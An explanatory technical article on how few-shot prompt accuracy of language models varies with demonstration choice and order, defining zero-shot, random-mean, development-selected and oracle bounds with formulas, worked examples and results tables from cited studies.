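# How well a language model can classify through prompting: estimating the range from weak to oracle example selection

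## What is being bounded, and which labels each bound uses

Text classification means giving a text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or one of 77 kinds of request for a message to a bank. The older way to build a classifier is to train it on thousands of labelled texts. A large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict how a text continues, can classify without this extra training. The user writes the task into the model's input (the prompt), often with a few labelled examples, and reads the label from the continuation. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it does not change the model's weights.

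When a language model classifies through prompting, its accuracy depends on which examples the user puts in the prompt. A single accuracy figure therefore describes the model together with one prompt, so evaluators who want to describe the model itself usually report a range. Random or deliberately weak examples give the low end. The high end comes from examples chosen with the help of labels that an ordinary user would not have. An ordinary user here has the model, a description of the task and at most a handful of labelled examples. Researchers call both ends "bounds", but they don't all mean the same thing by the word.

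### From prompt to label

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a very small prompt. It contains two labelled film comments, "Subpar acting" (Negative) and "Beautiful film" (Positive), followed by a new comment, "Amazing", with its label left blank. The model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could fill the blank. The evaluator ignores all of them except Positive and Negative, and takes the more probable one as the model's answer.

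Each labelled example placed before the new item is a demonstration, and the ordered list of them is the demonstration set. Positive and Negative are the label words, which stand in for the classes. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction and no demonstrations. In symbols, close to those of Zhang, Feng and Tan (2022), in *Active Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, the predicted label for an item $x$ after a demonstration set $D$ is

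$$\hat y(x, D) = \arg\max_{y \in Y} \; p(y \mid D, x)$$

where $Y$ is the list of label words and $p$ is the model's probability.

The same examples in a new order count as a new demonstration set, because order changes the model's answers. When Zhao and colleagues shuffled four demonstrations in the prompt for a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, accuracy on film reviews ranged from 54.3% to 93.4%. The effect looks smaller on newer models. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models of up to 27 billion parameters, plus GPT-5 nano. The average standard deviation in accuracy was about 2.0 points when they reordered a fixed set of examples and 2.3 points when they swapped the examples themselves.

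The label words can also cause errors. Choosing the more probable word is sound in principle, but *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) points out that a model may spread its probability for "yes" over many ways of saying yes, which makes the probability of the word itself too low. Listing the permitted answers in the prompt helps. Models also favor common words. On a topic dataset with 14 equally frequent classes, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 predicted "book" eleven times as often as "artist".

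Labels longer than one token need a scoring rule. "Very positive" and "very negative" share their first token, so the first token alone cannot separate them. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, set out the main options. The simplest adds up the log-probabilities of a label's tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$:

$$S(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

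A common variant divides $S(y)$ by $n$, because every extra token can only lower the sum and long labels would otherwise lose out.

Many evaluators now let the model write its answer and have a program search the text for the label, instead of using probabilities. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes probability scoring as more common for models that have only been pretrained, and matching the written answer as standard for models further trained to follow instructions. Cook and Song compared the methods on eleven open-weight models and five datasets with 3 to 151 labels, and found that the choice of method rarely changed accuracy significantly. Replacing the labels with single-token stand-ins such as letters lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points on average. All their prompts were zero-shot, so the results may not apply to prompts with demonstrations. An evaluator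 who wants to measure the effect of demonstrations should keep the label words and reading method constant, or the range will include their effects too.

### Accuracy as a function of the demonstration set

An evaluator's labelled data fall into three parts. The pool holds the examples that can be used as demonstrations. The development set holds other examples, which the evaluator uses to choose between prompts. The test set holds the remaining examples, whose labels the evaluator uses only to score a prompt after making that choice. A selection rule is any procedure for picking a set of demonstrations, from random drawing to exhaustive search.

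A selection rule chooses from a list of candidate sets, $C$, which is nearly always a small fraction of the sets the pool allows. A pool of $N$ examples yields $\binom{N}{k}k!$ ordered sets of $k$ demonstrations (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Easier to Judge than to Find*). Zhang and colleagues drew four demonstrations from a pool of 100, which allows 94,109,400 ordered sets, and one of their selection rules tries ten of them.

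Let $s(x, D)$ equal 1 if the model labels item $x$ correctly after demonstration set $D$, and 0 if it does not. The accuracy of $D$ on a test set $T$ is then the average

$$A(D; T) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} s(x, D)$$

With the model, instruction, label words and test items fixed, accuracy depends only on $D$, and the range describes how it varies with $D$. The accuracy on the test items, $A(D; T)$, is an estimate of $A(D)$, the accuracy the same prompt would have on an unlimited number of new items of the same kind.

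Evaluators report five quantities built from this function. Zero-shot accuracy is its value with no demonstrations at all:

$$A_{\text{zero}} = A(\varnothing; T)$$

The mean over random sets averages the scores of $R$ demonstration sets drawn blindly from the pool:

$$A_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} A(D_r; T)$$

A user with $k$ labelled examples and no way to compare prompts should expect the mean score over random demonstration sets. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, drew a new random set for every test item. This estimates the same mean but doesn't show how much scores vary between sets, because each set is used for only one item.

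Next comes the accuracy of the set chosen on development data. The evaluator scores every candidate on the development set $V$, keeps the winner, and reports the winner's score on the test set:

$$\hat D = \arg\max_{D \in C} A(D; V), \qquad A_{\text{dev}} = A(\hat D; T)$$

The task-level oracle is the one demonstration set, used for every item, that scores best on labels an ordinary user would not have. In its strict form those are the test labels themselves:

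$$A_{\text{task}} = \max_{D \in C} A(D; T)$$

The per-item oracle moves the maximum inside the average. It picks a demonstration set separately for each test item, with the help of that item's true label, and so counts an item as correct if any candidate gets it right:

$$A_{\text{item}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} \max_{D \in C} s(x, D)$$

All five need test labels for the scoring. They differ in the labels they consume before that.

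| Quantity | Labels in the prompt | Further labels used to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot accuracy | none | none |
| Mean over random sets | $k$ per set | none |
| Set chosen on development data | $k$ | the whole development set |
| Task-level oracle | $k$ | the whole test set |
| Per-item oracle | $k$, possibly different ones for each item | the item's own label |

The entries in the last column are easy to overlook. Wang and colleagues, for example, draw random sets with exactly one example per class, which requires knowing the labels in the pool. The GPT-3 paper tried several numbers of demonstrations on development data where possible and used the best one on the test set. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, call this "tuned" few-shot learning. They reserve "true" few-shot learning for cases where the few examples provided are the only labels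 available, both for choosing the prompt and for filling it. They argue that if a large development set exists, the fair comparison is with an ordinary classifier trained on all the same labels. That seems right, and it applies even more strongly to the oracle bounds.

Papers use the term "oracle" differently. Li and colleagues use it strictly, for the maximum accuracy over all orderings on their 500 test items. They score up to 128 orderings, choose one on 1,000 development items, and compare its test accuracy with that maximum and with the average over all orderings. Zhang and colleagues' oracles choose on a separate set of 100 labelled items, which is selection on development data by the formulas above. They count as oracles only because the user Zhang and colleagues have in mind does not have those 100 labels.

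### A toy example

Suppose there are three candidate demonstration sets, A, B and C, and ten test items.

| Demonstration set | Items 1–5 | Item 6 | Items 7–8 | Item 9 | Item 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | 80% |
| B | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | 70% |
| C | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | 60% |
| At least one set right | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 100% |

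The worst set scores 60% and the mean is 70%. The task-level oracle is A, which scores 80%, and the per-item oracle scores 100%. A set chosen on development data could score anywhere from 60% to 80%. If B scores highest on a small development set, the evaluator reports 70%, which is no better than the average result of choosing a set at random.

For a given list of candidates and a given test set, the worst score is always at most the mean, the mean at most the task-level oracle, and the task-level oracle at most the per-item oracle. Zero-shot accuracy has no fixed place in that order, so it should not be treated as the floor of the range. Wang and colleagues compared zero-shot accuracy with accuracy using randomly drawn demonstrations on five classification datasets. For the open model Qwen2.5-7B, demonstrations raised accuracy on question types from 63.1% to 80.3% but lowered it on film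 reviews from 95.4% to 93.4%. Zhao and colleagues saw a larger drop with GPT-3 on the 14-class topic dataset, from 36.0% with no demonstrations to 25.9% with one, because the model tended to repeat the label of the single example.

The step from 80% to 100% in the toy table is suspect. It comes entirely from items 9 and 10, and it requires knowing to use B for item 9 and C for item 10, since no single prompt gets both right. The gain also grows with the number of candidates, even though the model itself doesn't improve. Wang and colleagues note that if a random demonstration set succeeds on an item with probability $\rho$, at least one of $K$ independent draws succeeds with probability $1-(1-\rho)^K$. Item 10 succeeds with one set in three, so one random draw solves it 33% of the time, at least one of three draws solves it 70% of the time, and at least one of ten solves it 98% of the time.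 In a two-label task, two useless prompts are enough for a per-item oracle score of 100%: one that makes the model always answer Positive and one that makes it always answer Negative.

### What each bound bounds

The most interesting quantity the range might bound is the model's ability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". It also separates competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it). On this view, success on fresh data is strong evidence that a model has the capability, but a bad score is only weak evidence that it lacks it, because the prompt may be at fault.

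That asymmetry makes any single prompt's accuracy a lower bound on ability. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) shows this for factual knowledge. BERT-base, an early language model, correctly completed 31.1% of facts with hand-written fill-in-the-blank prompts, 34.1% with the best single prompts from an automatic search, and 39.6% with a weighted combination of prompts. The model was the same each time, so 31.1% understated what it could supply, and 39.6% may also be an underestimate.

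The same reasoning applies to the high end of the range. A's 80% in the toy table is not yet proof of what the model can do, because the evaluator picked A for that score. *The Price of Choosing Examples* (Li and Long, 2026) shows that the score on the data used for choosing tends to overstate the winner's accuracy. Suppose the evaluator then runs A on 500 new items and it gets 390 right, or 78%. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, says that with 95% confidence the accuracy on an unlimited supply of new items is at least the observed share minus $\sqrt{\ln(20)/(2n)}$. With $n = 500$ that subtracts 5.5 points, so the model can do at least 72.5%. With ten new items it would subtract 39 points, leaving a bound too low to be much use. Although the figure comes from oracle selection, it is still a lower bound on the model's ability, because a fourth demonstration set, a clearer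 instruction or more demonstrations might beat it.

This check cannot be applied to the per-item oracle's 100%, because the oracle chooses each prompt using the item's label, and a fresh item has no label available. Showing that the model can achieve any of that accuracy would require a rule that selects prompts without the label.

The best score from an exhaustive search is an upper bound for any rule that picks one demonstration set from the same candidates and is scored on the same items. In the toy table, no rule that uses just one of A, B or C for all ten items can score above 80%. A demonstration set outside the list might score higher, and B might score 90% on ten other items. The per-item oracle is likewise an upper bound for any rule that picks a candidate for each item and accepts its answer. It does not bound methods that combine candidates. Suppose a model assigns three labels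 probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 after one demonstration set, and 0.05, 0.45 and 0.50 after another. Neither set alone yields the middle label, but averaging the probabilities does. If the middle label is correct, averaging beats the oracle on that item.

If the search is not exhaustive, an oracle's score is not guaranteed to be an upper bound even for the candidates searched. Jiang and colleagues count a fact as known if any of their generated prompts retrieves it, and they call this per-item oracle the upper bound for those prompts. Cui and Sachan (2025), in *Investigating the Zone of Proximal Development of Language Models for In-Context Learning*, call a very similar construction "only a lower bound" on ideal performance. They shortlist candidate demonstrations for each item, then repeatedly add the one that most raises the probability of the true answer. Both descriptions are correct,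 because Jiang and colleagues check every prompt on a fixed list, so no choice from the list can do better, whereas a greedy search can miss a combination that works.

The word "bound" misleads in a different way at the bottom of the range. Perez and colleagues include the worst prompt in their comparison "as a lower bound", meaning the lowest result that choosing among their candidates could yield. The label is fair for that purpose, but the worst prompt's score is not an upper limit on the model's ability, because a better prompt exists by construction. It is the weakest evidence on the list of what the model can do, and sometimes it is no evidence at all. The worst of 30 random sets that Zhang and colleagues gave to GPT-2 on a six-way task scored 10.0%, below the 16.7% expected from blind guessing. The worst score measures how much a user could lose through an unlucky choice of examples,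 which matters to someone about to deploy the classifier with whatever examples are at hand.

Evaluators of frontier AI systems use "upper bound" and "lower bound" with another reference point. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) contrasts agents' average performance with their "upper bound", the best result they can achieve with careful elicitation. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) calls a provider's capability evaluation a lower bound, because an outsider with better tools or more computing power may get more out of the same model. The best result anyone has obtained is both the highest observed score and a minimum for what the model can do. The elicitation error is the gap between that result and the best that a stated set of methods and effort could reach.

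## Random and deliberately weak examples

The simplest way to measure the low end of the range is to draw a demonstration set at random, score it, and repeat with new draws. The spread of the scores shows how much they depend on which examples were drawn, and with early language models the spread was large.

### Early models

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) changed only the order of the examples. They tried all 24 orders of four labelled film reviews on versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 with 0.1 to 175 billion parameters. Some orders gave more than 85% accuracy, while others gave about 50%, no better than guessing between two labels. Most of the bad prompts made the model give far too many reviews the same label.

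An example order that suits one model may be useless for another. One order scored 88.7% with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 51.6% with the 0.8-billion-parameter version. The rank correlation of the 24 scores between the GPT-3 models with 2.7 and 175 billion parameters was 0.05, which is close to no relationship. An evaluator therefore can't use one bad prompt as the low end for every model.

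Zhang and colleagues also varied the examples, giving a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 thirty random sets of four demonstrations on each of four tasks. The best and worst sets were more than 30 points apart on every task, and on three of the four the worst set scored below chance. To test whether bad ordering caused the low scores, they used 100 extra labelled items to find the best of the 24 orders for each set. This raised accuracy by 8.1 points on average. But on AG News, a dataset of news articles with four topics, the sets still ranged from 32.7% to 79.6% in their best orders, which means that many of them were bad for this model.

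They also tried calibration, which Zhao and colleagues proposed for GPT-3. This method measures which labels the model rates as more probable when the input is meaningless, such as "N/A", and adjusts the probabilities to cancel that bias. GPT-2's results still varied widely, with AG News scores from 26.1% to 79.5%. Calibration worked better on Babbage, a small GPT-3 model, where it cut the standard deviation across five random sets on AG News from 14.0 to 6.1 points. Some of Babbage's variation between example sets therefore came from label bias, which a user can remove without labeling more examples.

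### Separating selection from order

In 2025, Li and colleagues measured the effects of demonstration choice and order in one experiment. For each task, they arranged ten sets of demonstrations in ten orders each, giving 100 prompts, and scored every prompt on the same 500 test items. Five of the tasks were classification: AG News, two sets of New York Times articles (by topic and by location), the 14 topics of DBpedia, and the multiple-choice exam MMLU. Prompts for these tasks held twice as many demonstrations as there were classes, or 8 to 28. Other tasks, such as school mathematics, required free-form answers. The smallest open model had 0.5 billion parameters, and the only commercial model was OpenAI's GPT-5 nano.

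To put sets of different examples in the same order, Li and colleagues sort each set by label and then alphabetically, and apply the same shuffle to every sorted list. Order sensitivity is the standard deviation over the ten orders of one set, averaged over the sets. Selection sensitivity is the standard deviation over the ten sets under one shuffle, averaged over the shuffles.

Over all models and tasks, this gives the averages already mentioned, more exactly 2.25 points for selection and 1.97 for order. On the five classification datasets alone the averages were about 2.5 and 2.3. Li and colleagues conclude that order can matter as much as selection. The numbers support a slightly weaker claim. Write the accuracy of set $i$ in order $j$ as

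$$a_{ij} = \mu + s_i + o_j + g_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $s_i$ is how much better or worse set $i$ does on average, $o_j$ is the same for order $j$, and $g_{ij}$ is whatever is peculiar to that combination, including noise. With independent terms, the two sensitivities correspond to

$$\text{selection: } \sqrt{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_g^2} \qquad\qquad \text{order: } \sqrt{\sigma_o^2 + \sigma_g^2}$$

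The combination term, $\sigma_g$, appears in both figures, so they would be equal even if no set or order were good in general and each prompt's score depended only on its particular combination of the two. The experiment therefore shows that reordering a set changes its score about as much as replacing the set does, but it doesn't show that some orders are good whatever the examples. If a user draws both the set and the order at random, the total spread is $\sqrt{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_o^2 + \sigma_g^2}$, which is between 2.3 and 3.0 points based on these averages.

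Some example sets gave much lower accuracy than the average. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the standard deviation across sets was 1.4 points on AG News and 13.2 on DBpedia. For Gemma-3-27B, it was 0.8 on AG News and 9.3 on MMLU. Oddly, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged only 32.6% on DBpedia, while a 1-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 63.9%. The larger model can surely recognize the topics at least as well, so the prompts may have disrupted the format of its answers more than its ability to classify.

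### How much of the spread is noise

A score on 500 items is only an estimate. At 80% accuracy its standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 500}$, or 1.8 points, which is close to the whole spread that Li and colleagues report. That comparison is too harsh, though, because all their prompts faced the same items. A difficult batch of items lowers every score together and leaves the spread alone. The noise that matters comes from items on which the prompts disagree. Suppose all the prompts are equally accurate in the long run, but any two of them differ in correctness on a share $d$ of the items. Their scores on $n$ items will then have a standard deviation of about

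$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}$$

With 500 items, this noise is 1.0 point if the prompts disagree on 10% of items, and 1.4 points if they disagree on 20%. The square of the observed spread is the sum of the squares of the real spread and the noise, so an observed spread of 2.25 points would correspond to a real spread of about 2.0 points in the first case and 1.8 in the second. Most of the average spread is therefore real, but this may not hold for the steadiest models. For example, equally good prompts would produce the 0.8-point spread of Gemma-3-27B on AG News if they disagreed on 6% of the items.

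Shared test items also make it harder to estimate a margin of error for the score itself. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, reports standard deviations below 0.5 points across three runs of the same model with different random seeds. It warns against reading these as confidence intervals, because the choice of test items is the largest source of uncertainty and every run uses the same ones. The warning also applies to repeated draws of demonstrations. Even after a thousand draws, a mean measured on 500 items is still uncertain by nearly 2 points.

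Models can also give different answers to an identical prompt, and Li and colleagues report no repeat runs. Evaluators usually limit this noise by setting the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to zero. OpenAI's reasoning models do not allow that setting, as Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) note in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, so the lack of repeat runs matters most for GPT-5 nano. To measure order effects, Paruchuri and colleagues run the same input six times in one order and count the items whose answer changes. They then subtract that share from the share that changes over six different orders. Running one demonstration set several times would give the same kind of baseline.

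The scoring method can also create a spread in accuracy. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested twelve wordings of the prompt on a set of science questions. Across the wordings, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 points when they compared the probabilities of the answer options, and 0.5 points when another language model judged the written answers. They varied the wording, not the examples, so their result doesn't show that scoring causes the spread across example sets. But it is a reason to read the answers from the worst set before attributing its low accuracy to the examples.

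### Newer models

AG News appears in both experiments, which allows a rough comparison across generations of models.

| Model | Study | Demonstrations | Standard deviation across sets (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 345M | Zhang and colleagues | 4 | 9.3 |
| GPT-3 Ada | Zhang and colleagues | 4 | 17.5 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | Zhang and colleagues | 4 | 14.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Li and colleagues | 8 | 3.7 |
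| Qwen2.5-7B | Li and colleagues | 8 | 1.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Li and colleagues | 8 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5 nano | Li and colleagues | 8 | 3.0 |

The older figures come from only five example sets each, so they could easily be off by a third, and the prompts had half as many demonstrations. Even so, the spread on this dataset has fallen by roughly a factor of ten for the better models. Larger models already had a smaller spread in 2021. On film reviews, Lu and colleagues found a standard deviation of 10.7 points for GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters and 0.6 with 175 billion, although they could afford only two example sets for the larger model.

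Studies from 2026 mostly fit this pattern. *Decoupling Parcellation from Classification* (2026) tested five random selections of examples for detecting Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. The standard deviation of F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms, averaged 0.018 for a model with 685 billion parameters and 0.050 for one with 8 billion. The large model's five trials without examples still had a standard deviation of 0.014, so much of its small spread did not come from the examples. Results were less consistent in *TraceLLM* (2026), a study of tracing software requirements, where performance varied by 0.03 to 0.08 across five random sets of examples with five runs each.

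The number of demonstrations may also affect how much their order matters. Lu and colleagues found that adding more demonstrations didn't reliably reduce order effects in GPT-2. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports that with Qwen2.5-14B, the effect of order stays small on classification tasks, but performance on reasoning tasks depends more on order as the prompt gets longer.

None of these studies tests repeated random sets of examples for text classification on the strongest commercial models. The nearest evidence is from Paruchuri and colleagues, who changed the order of answer options, documents, evidence passages and images for 18 models available in May 2026. Across six orders, the answer changed at least once on 13% of items for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 17% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 19% for ChatGPT 5.5, compared with 62% for the smallest open model. These figures overstate the likely effect on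 accuracy, because an item counts even if only one of the six orders changes its answer, and changes from wrong to right cancel changes from right to wrong. For a large current model on an easy classification task, an accuracy spread of one or two percentage points across random example sets seems the best guess.

### Weak examples on purpose

Randomly drawn examples are bad only by accident. An evaluator can also weaken examples deliberately, most commonly by giving them random labels. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried this in a study on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. They asked pretrained-only Llama 3.1 models for true-or-false judgments, such as whether a solution to a math problem is correct. Half the examples were labeled True and half False, regardless of the facts.

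On three datasets, examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and accuracy with many correctly labelled examples. On the math problems, four randomly labelled examples raised accuracy by about 10 points to 61%, and correct labels raised it to about 68%. On a dataset of paired chatbot replies, accuracy with one randomly labelled example was within a point of accuracy with correctly labelled ones. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that examples make the task and the answer format clearer to the model even when the labels are random.

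Random labels are therefore a poor floor but a very useful comparison. They require only unlabelled texts and the names of the classes, and an evaluator can use them to see how much of the benefit of demonstrations comes from the labels. The result depends heavily on the dataset. When the task was to tell whether a man or a woman had written a blog post, random labels lowered accuracy well below the zero-shot figure of about 75%. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built harder datasets, including political statements that a model could sort either by truth or by party. Most of the methods they tested, including random-label prompts, sorted by whichever feature was more prominent, whatever the prompt asked for. That makes sense for random labels, which contain no information about which feature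 counts.

Correct labels don't guarantee good demonstrations either. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) edited 32 film-review demonstrations to flip their sentiment, for instance by changing "I can say" to "I can't say", and updated each label to match. With all 32 edited, accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 96.4% to 56.9% for Llama-2-7B and from 98.2% to 66.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over 100 random runs. The models had apparently learned to reverse the sentiment and did so on ordinary reviews too. Replacing the demonstration reviews with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east" lowered accuracy only mildly. The largest Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models were almost unaffected by the flipped reviews.

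*Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) tests a milder kind of weakness by comparing ambiguous examples, which leave the intended task unclear, with examples that identify it. The ambiguous examples gave lower accuracy on both tasks, even on Qwen models with 30 and 235 billion parameters. The gap generally grew as the prompt held more examples, so adding examples doesn't help much if they are all ambiguous in the same way.

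Choosing low-scoring examples has had less effect than one might expect. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, scored each example by the average accuracy of the prompts in which it appeared. They built prompts for Llama2-13B from the six lowest-scoring examples, for the task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question. Accuracy stayed at the zero-shot level. The six highest-scoring examples raised accuracy above that level, and random examples raised it further, but with much more variation. This result covers only one model and one dataset, but it suggests that a set of examples can perform better or worse than their individual scores would predict.

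Deliberately weak demonstrations can beat zero-shot prompting or bring a model's accuracy close to chance, depending on how they are made weak. The low end of a range measured with such examples means little unless the evaluator says exactly how they were weakened.

### The worst of R draws

Many evaluators skip the recipe and report the lowest score among their random sets. The trouble is that this number depends on how many sets they drew. Take the 5th percentile, the score that only 5% of all possible sets fall below. One random set avoids the bottom 5% with probability 0.95, and $R$ independent sets all avoid it with probability $0.95^R$. The chance that the worst of them falls below the 5th percentile is therefore

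$$1 - 0.95^R$$

At $R = 30$, the number Zhang and colleagues used, this is 79%. The table shows how the lowest score changes with the number of draws. The last column assumes scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

| Sets drawn | Chance the lowest is below the 5th percentile | Average percentile of the lowest | Expected distance below the mean (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
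| 5 | 23% | 17th | 2.7 |
| 10 | 40% | 9th | 3.5 |
| 30 | 79% | 3rd | 4.7 |
| 100 | 99% | 1st | 5.8 |

The gap between the best and worst scores grows with the number of example sets drawn, so raw gaps from studies with different numbers of draws are not directly comparable. For the same model and task, an evaluator who draws 100 sets will report a lower minimum and a higher maximum than one who draws five. Thirty draws from a bell curve span about 4.1 standard deviations on average. By that measure, the 30-point gap in GPT-2 implies a standard deviation of at least 7 points, while the standard deviation of 2.3 points that Li and colleagues found would give a gap of about 9 points.

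Noise lowers the minimum score in a set of prompts. Suppose 30 prompts are equally accurate in the long run and any two disagree on 20% of 500 test items. The lowest score will still be nearly 3 percentage points below the average, but the same prompt should score about average on a fresh test set.

Drawing more example sets makes the mean more precise without pushing it up or down. With a standard deviation of 2.3 points, 30 sets give a standard error of about 0.4 points, apart from the uncertainty due to the test items. A stated low percentile is also a fixed target, and unlike the mean, it shows how bad an unlucky draw would be. With 30 sets, there is a 21% chance that none falls in the bottom 5%, so the 10th percentile is more sensible to report than the 5th. With 100 sets, there is about a 97% chance that the true 5th percentile lies between the lowest and tenth-lowest scores. The mean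 and the percentile both depend on how the evaluator draws the sets, including the pool, the number of demonstrations and whether every class must appear.

Zero-shot accuracy belongs next to the results for random and weak examples because a user can always leave the examples out, though this sometimes makes accuracy much lower. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to classify images, many of which contradict expectations, such as a peacock with three legs. Averaged over ten fixed sets of 16 demonstrations per task, accuracy rose from 44.1% with no demonstrations to 74.5% for Qwen3.5-27B, and from 75.2% to 86.6% for Gemma-4-31B.

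In other cases the user would do better without examples. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) tested five models on 200 AG News articles with zero to eight examples. Llama 3.1 8B improved from an F1 of 0.53 to 0.86 with a single example. But Llama 3.3 70B dropped from 0.91 to 0.64 with two, and Llama 4 Scout from 0.88 to 0.69 with one, and neither regained its zero-shot score with any number they tried. They used only one set for each number of examples, so some of those drops may be due to an unlucky choice of examples. Testing 30 random sets would settle that, and would take 6,000 short queries per model for each number of examples.

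## Searching for the best example set with held-out labels

An evaluator who has scored 30 random demonstration sets can build the simplest kind of task-level oracle by keeping the best set instead of averaging the scores. Most researchers choose the set using development labels, although the strict definition of an oracle uses test labels.

### How large the search is

Trying every example set is infeasible even for short prompts. Zhang and colleagues scored each candidate on 100 development items, so trying all 94,109,400 ordered sets of four from their pool of 100 would have taken 9.4 billion queries. Even ignoring order, there are 3.9 million sets. *In-context Example Selection with Influences* (Nguyen and Wong, 2023) used up to 52 demonstrations from a pool of 400, which allows more than $10^{133}$ ordered sets.

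A random search can find a good example set without trying most of the possible sets. By the same formula as for the worst of $R$ draws, the chance that at least one of $N$ draws is among the best share $q$ of all sets is $1-(1-q)^N$, however many sets there are. Ten draws have a 65% chance of including a set from the top tenth, but only a 10% chance of including one from the top hundredth. Raising the latter chance to 95% takes 299 draws. The untried sets matter only if a tiny fraction of them are much better than the rest.

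### Three ways to search

*Teach Better or Show Smarter?* (2024) describes the usual form of best-of-N search, which draws random example sets, scores each on validation data, and uses the best one for testing. It also describes an evolutionary version, which makes copies of the best set so far, swaps one example in each, scores the copies, and repeats from the new best set.

DSPy, a software library for building programs out of language-model calls, includes a similar tool. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (2024) describes how the tool runs the program on training inputs, keeps the runs that score well enough, and builds its candidate sets from them. The candidates therefore contain only examples the model already handles well, which may not be the most useful ones to show it. Benchmark evaluators have started to use such searches too.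 *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) compares randomly chosen examples with a search that uses up to 200 training and 300 validation examples. That search also optimizes the instruction, so its gains can't all be credited to the examples.

Greedy search builds a set one example at a time. It scores every example in the pool as a one-example prompt and keeps the best, then tries every remaining example alongside it, and continues until the prompt is full. With a pool of $N$ and $k$ demonstrations, the number of prompts to score is

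$$N + (N-1) + \dots + (N-k+1) = kN - \frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

With a pool of 100 and four demonstrations, the search needs 394 prompts, or 39,400 queries if each prompt is run on 100 development items. The number of prompts grows in proportion to the pool, although Zhang and colleagues describe the running time as "exponential". A pool of 1,000 would need 3,994 prompts.

Greedy search saves computation by never revisiting its earlier choices. Suppose examples A, B and C score 70%, 65% and 60% alone, while the pairs A+B, A+C and B+C score 72%, 71% and 85%. Greedy search picks A, then adds B, and never tries B+C. It also doesn't try other orders of the examples it has picked.

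The first step is especially worrying in classification because the model may repeat the label of a single demonstration. Chang and Jia (2022), in *Data Curation Alone Can Stabilize In-context Learning*, tested whether one-example scores carry over to prompts with three or four examples. They drew random prompts from the examples that did best alone. On GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, these prompts averaged 67.0% accuracy, against 65.2% for prompts drawn from the whole pool. Selecting examples by how well they did alongside others gave 72.4%.

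That better method scores each example by its average effect. The evaluator draws $M$ random sets, scores each on the development set $V$, and compares the sets that contain an example with the sets that don't. Nguyen and Wong call the difference the example's influence:

$$I(x_j) = \frac{1}{M_j}\sum_{D \ni x_j} A(D;V) \;-\; \frac{1}{M-M_j}\sum_{D \not\ni x_j} A(D;V)$$

where $M_j$ is the number of sets that contain example $x_j$. They then fill the prompt with the $k$ examples that have the highest influence, in any order. Chang and Jia use only the first term, under the name CondAcc. If every example appears in the same share $p$ of the sets, the two scores rank examples identically, because the influence is then the first term's distance from the overall mean, divided by $1-p$.

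Each prompt provides evidence about every example in it, which reduces the number of prompts needed. Nguyen and Wong wanted each of their 400 examples to appear at least 30 times on average, which takes 1,200 sets of ten or about 230 sets of 52. The method assumes that an example that helps in most sets will also help when combined with the other high-scoring examples. Nguyen and Wong checked this by fitting a model that adds up the examples' effects, and its predictions correlated strongly with the accuracy of sets it had not seen. But the assumption can fail, as it did in Schoch and Ji's experiment with Llama2-13B, where the six highest-scoring examples did worse than random ones.

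### What the oracles added for GPT-2

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues compared best-of-10 and greedy search on the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 with calibration. Both searches picked four demonstrations from 100 labelled examples and used 100 other labelled items to choose between sets. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Selection rule | Average | AG News (4 labels) | Amazon reviews (2) | Film reviews (2) | Question types (6) |
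|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.6 | 55.2 | 76.3 | 66.2 | 40.8 |
| Best of 10 | 72.5 | 72.1 | 91.1 | 81.1 | 45.6 |
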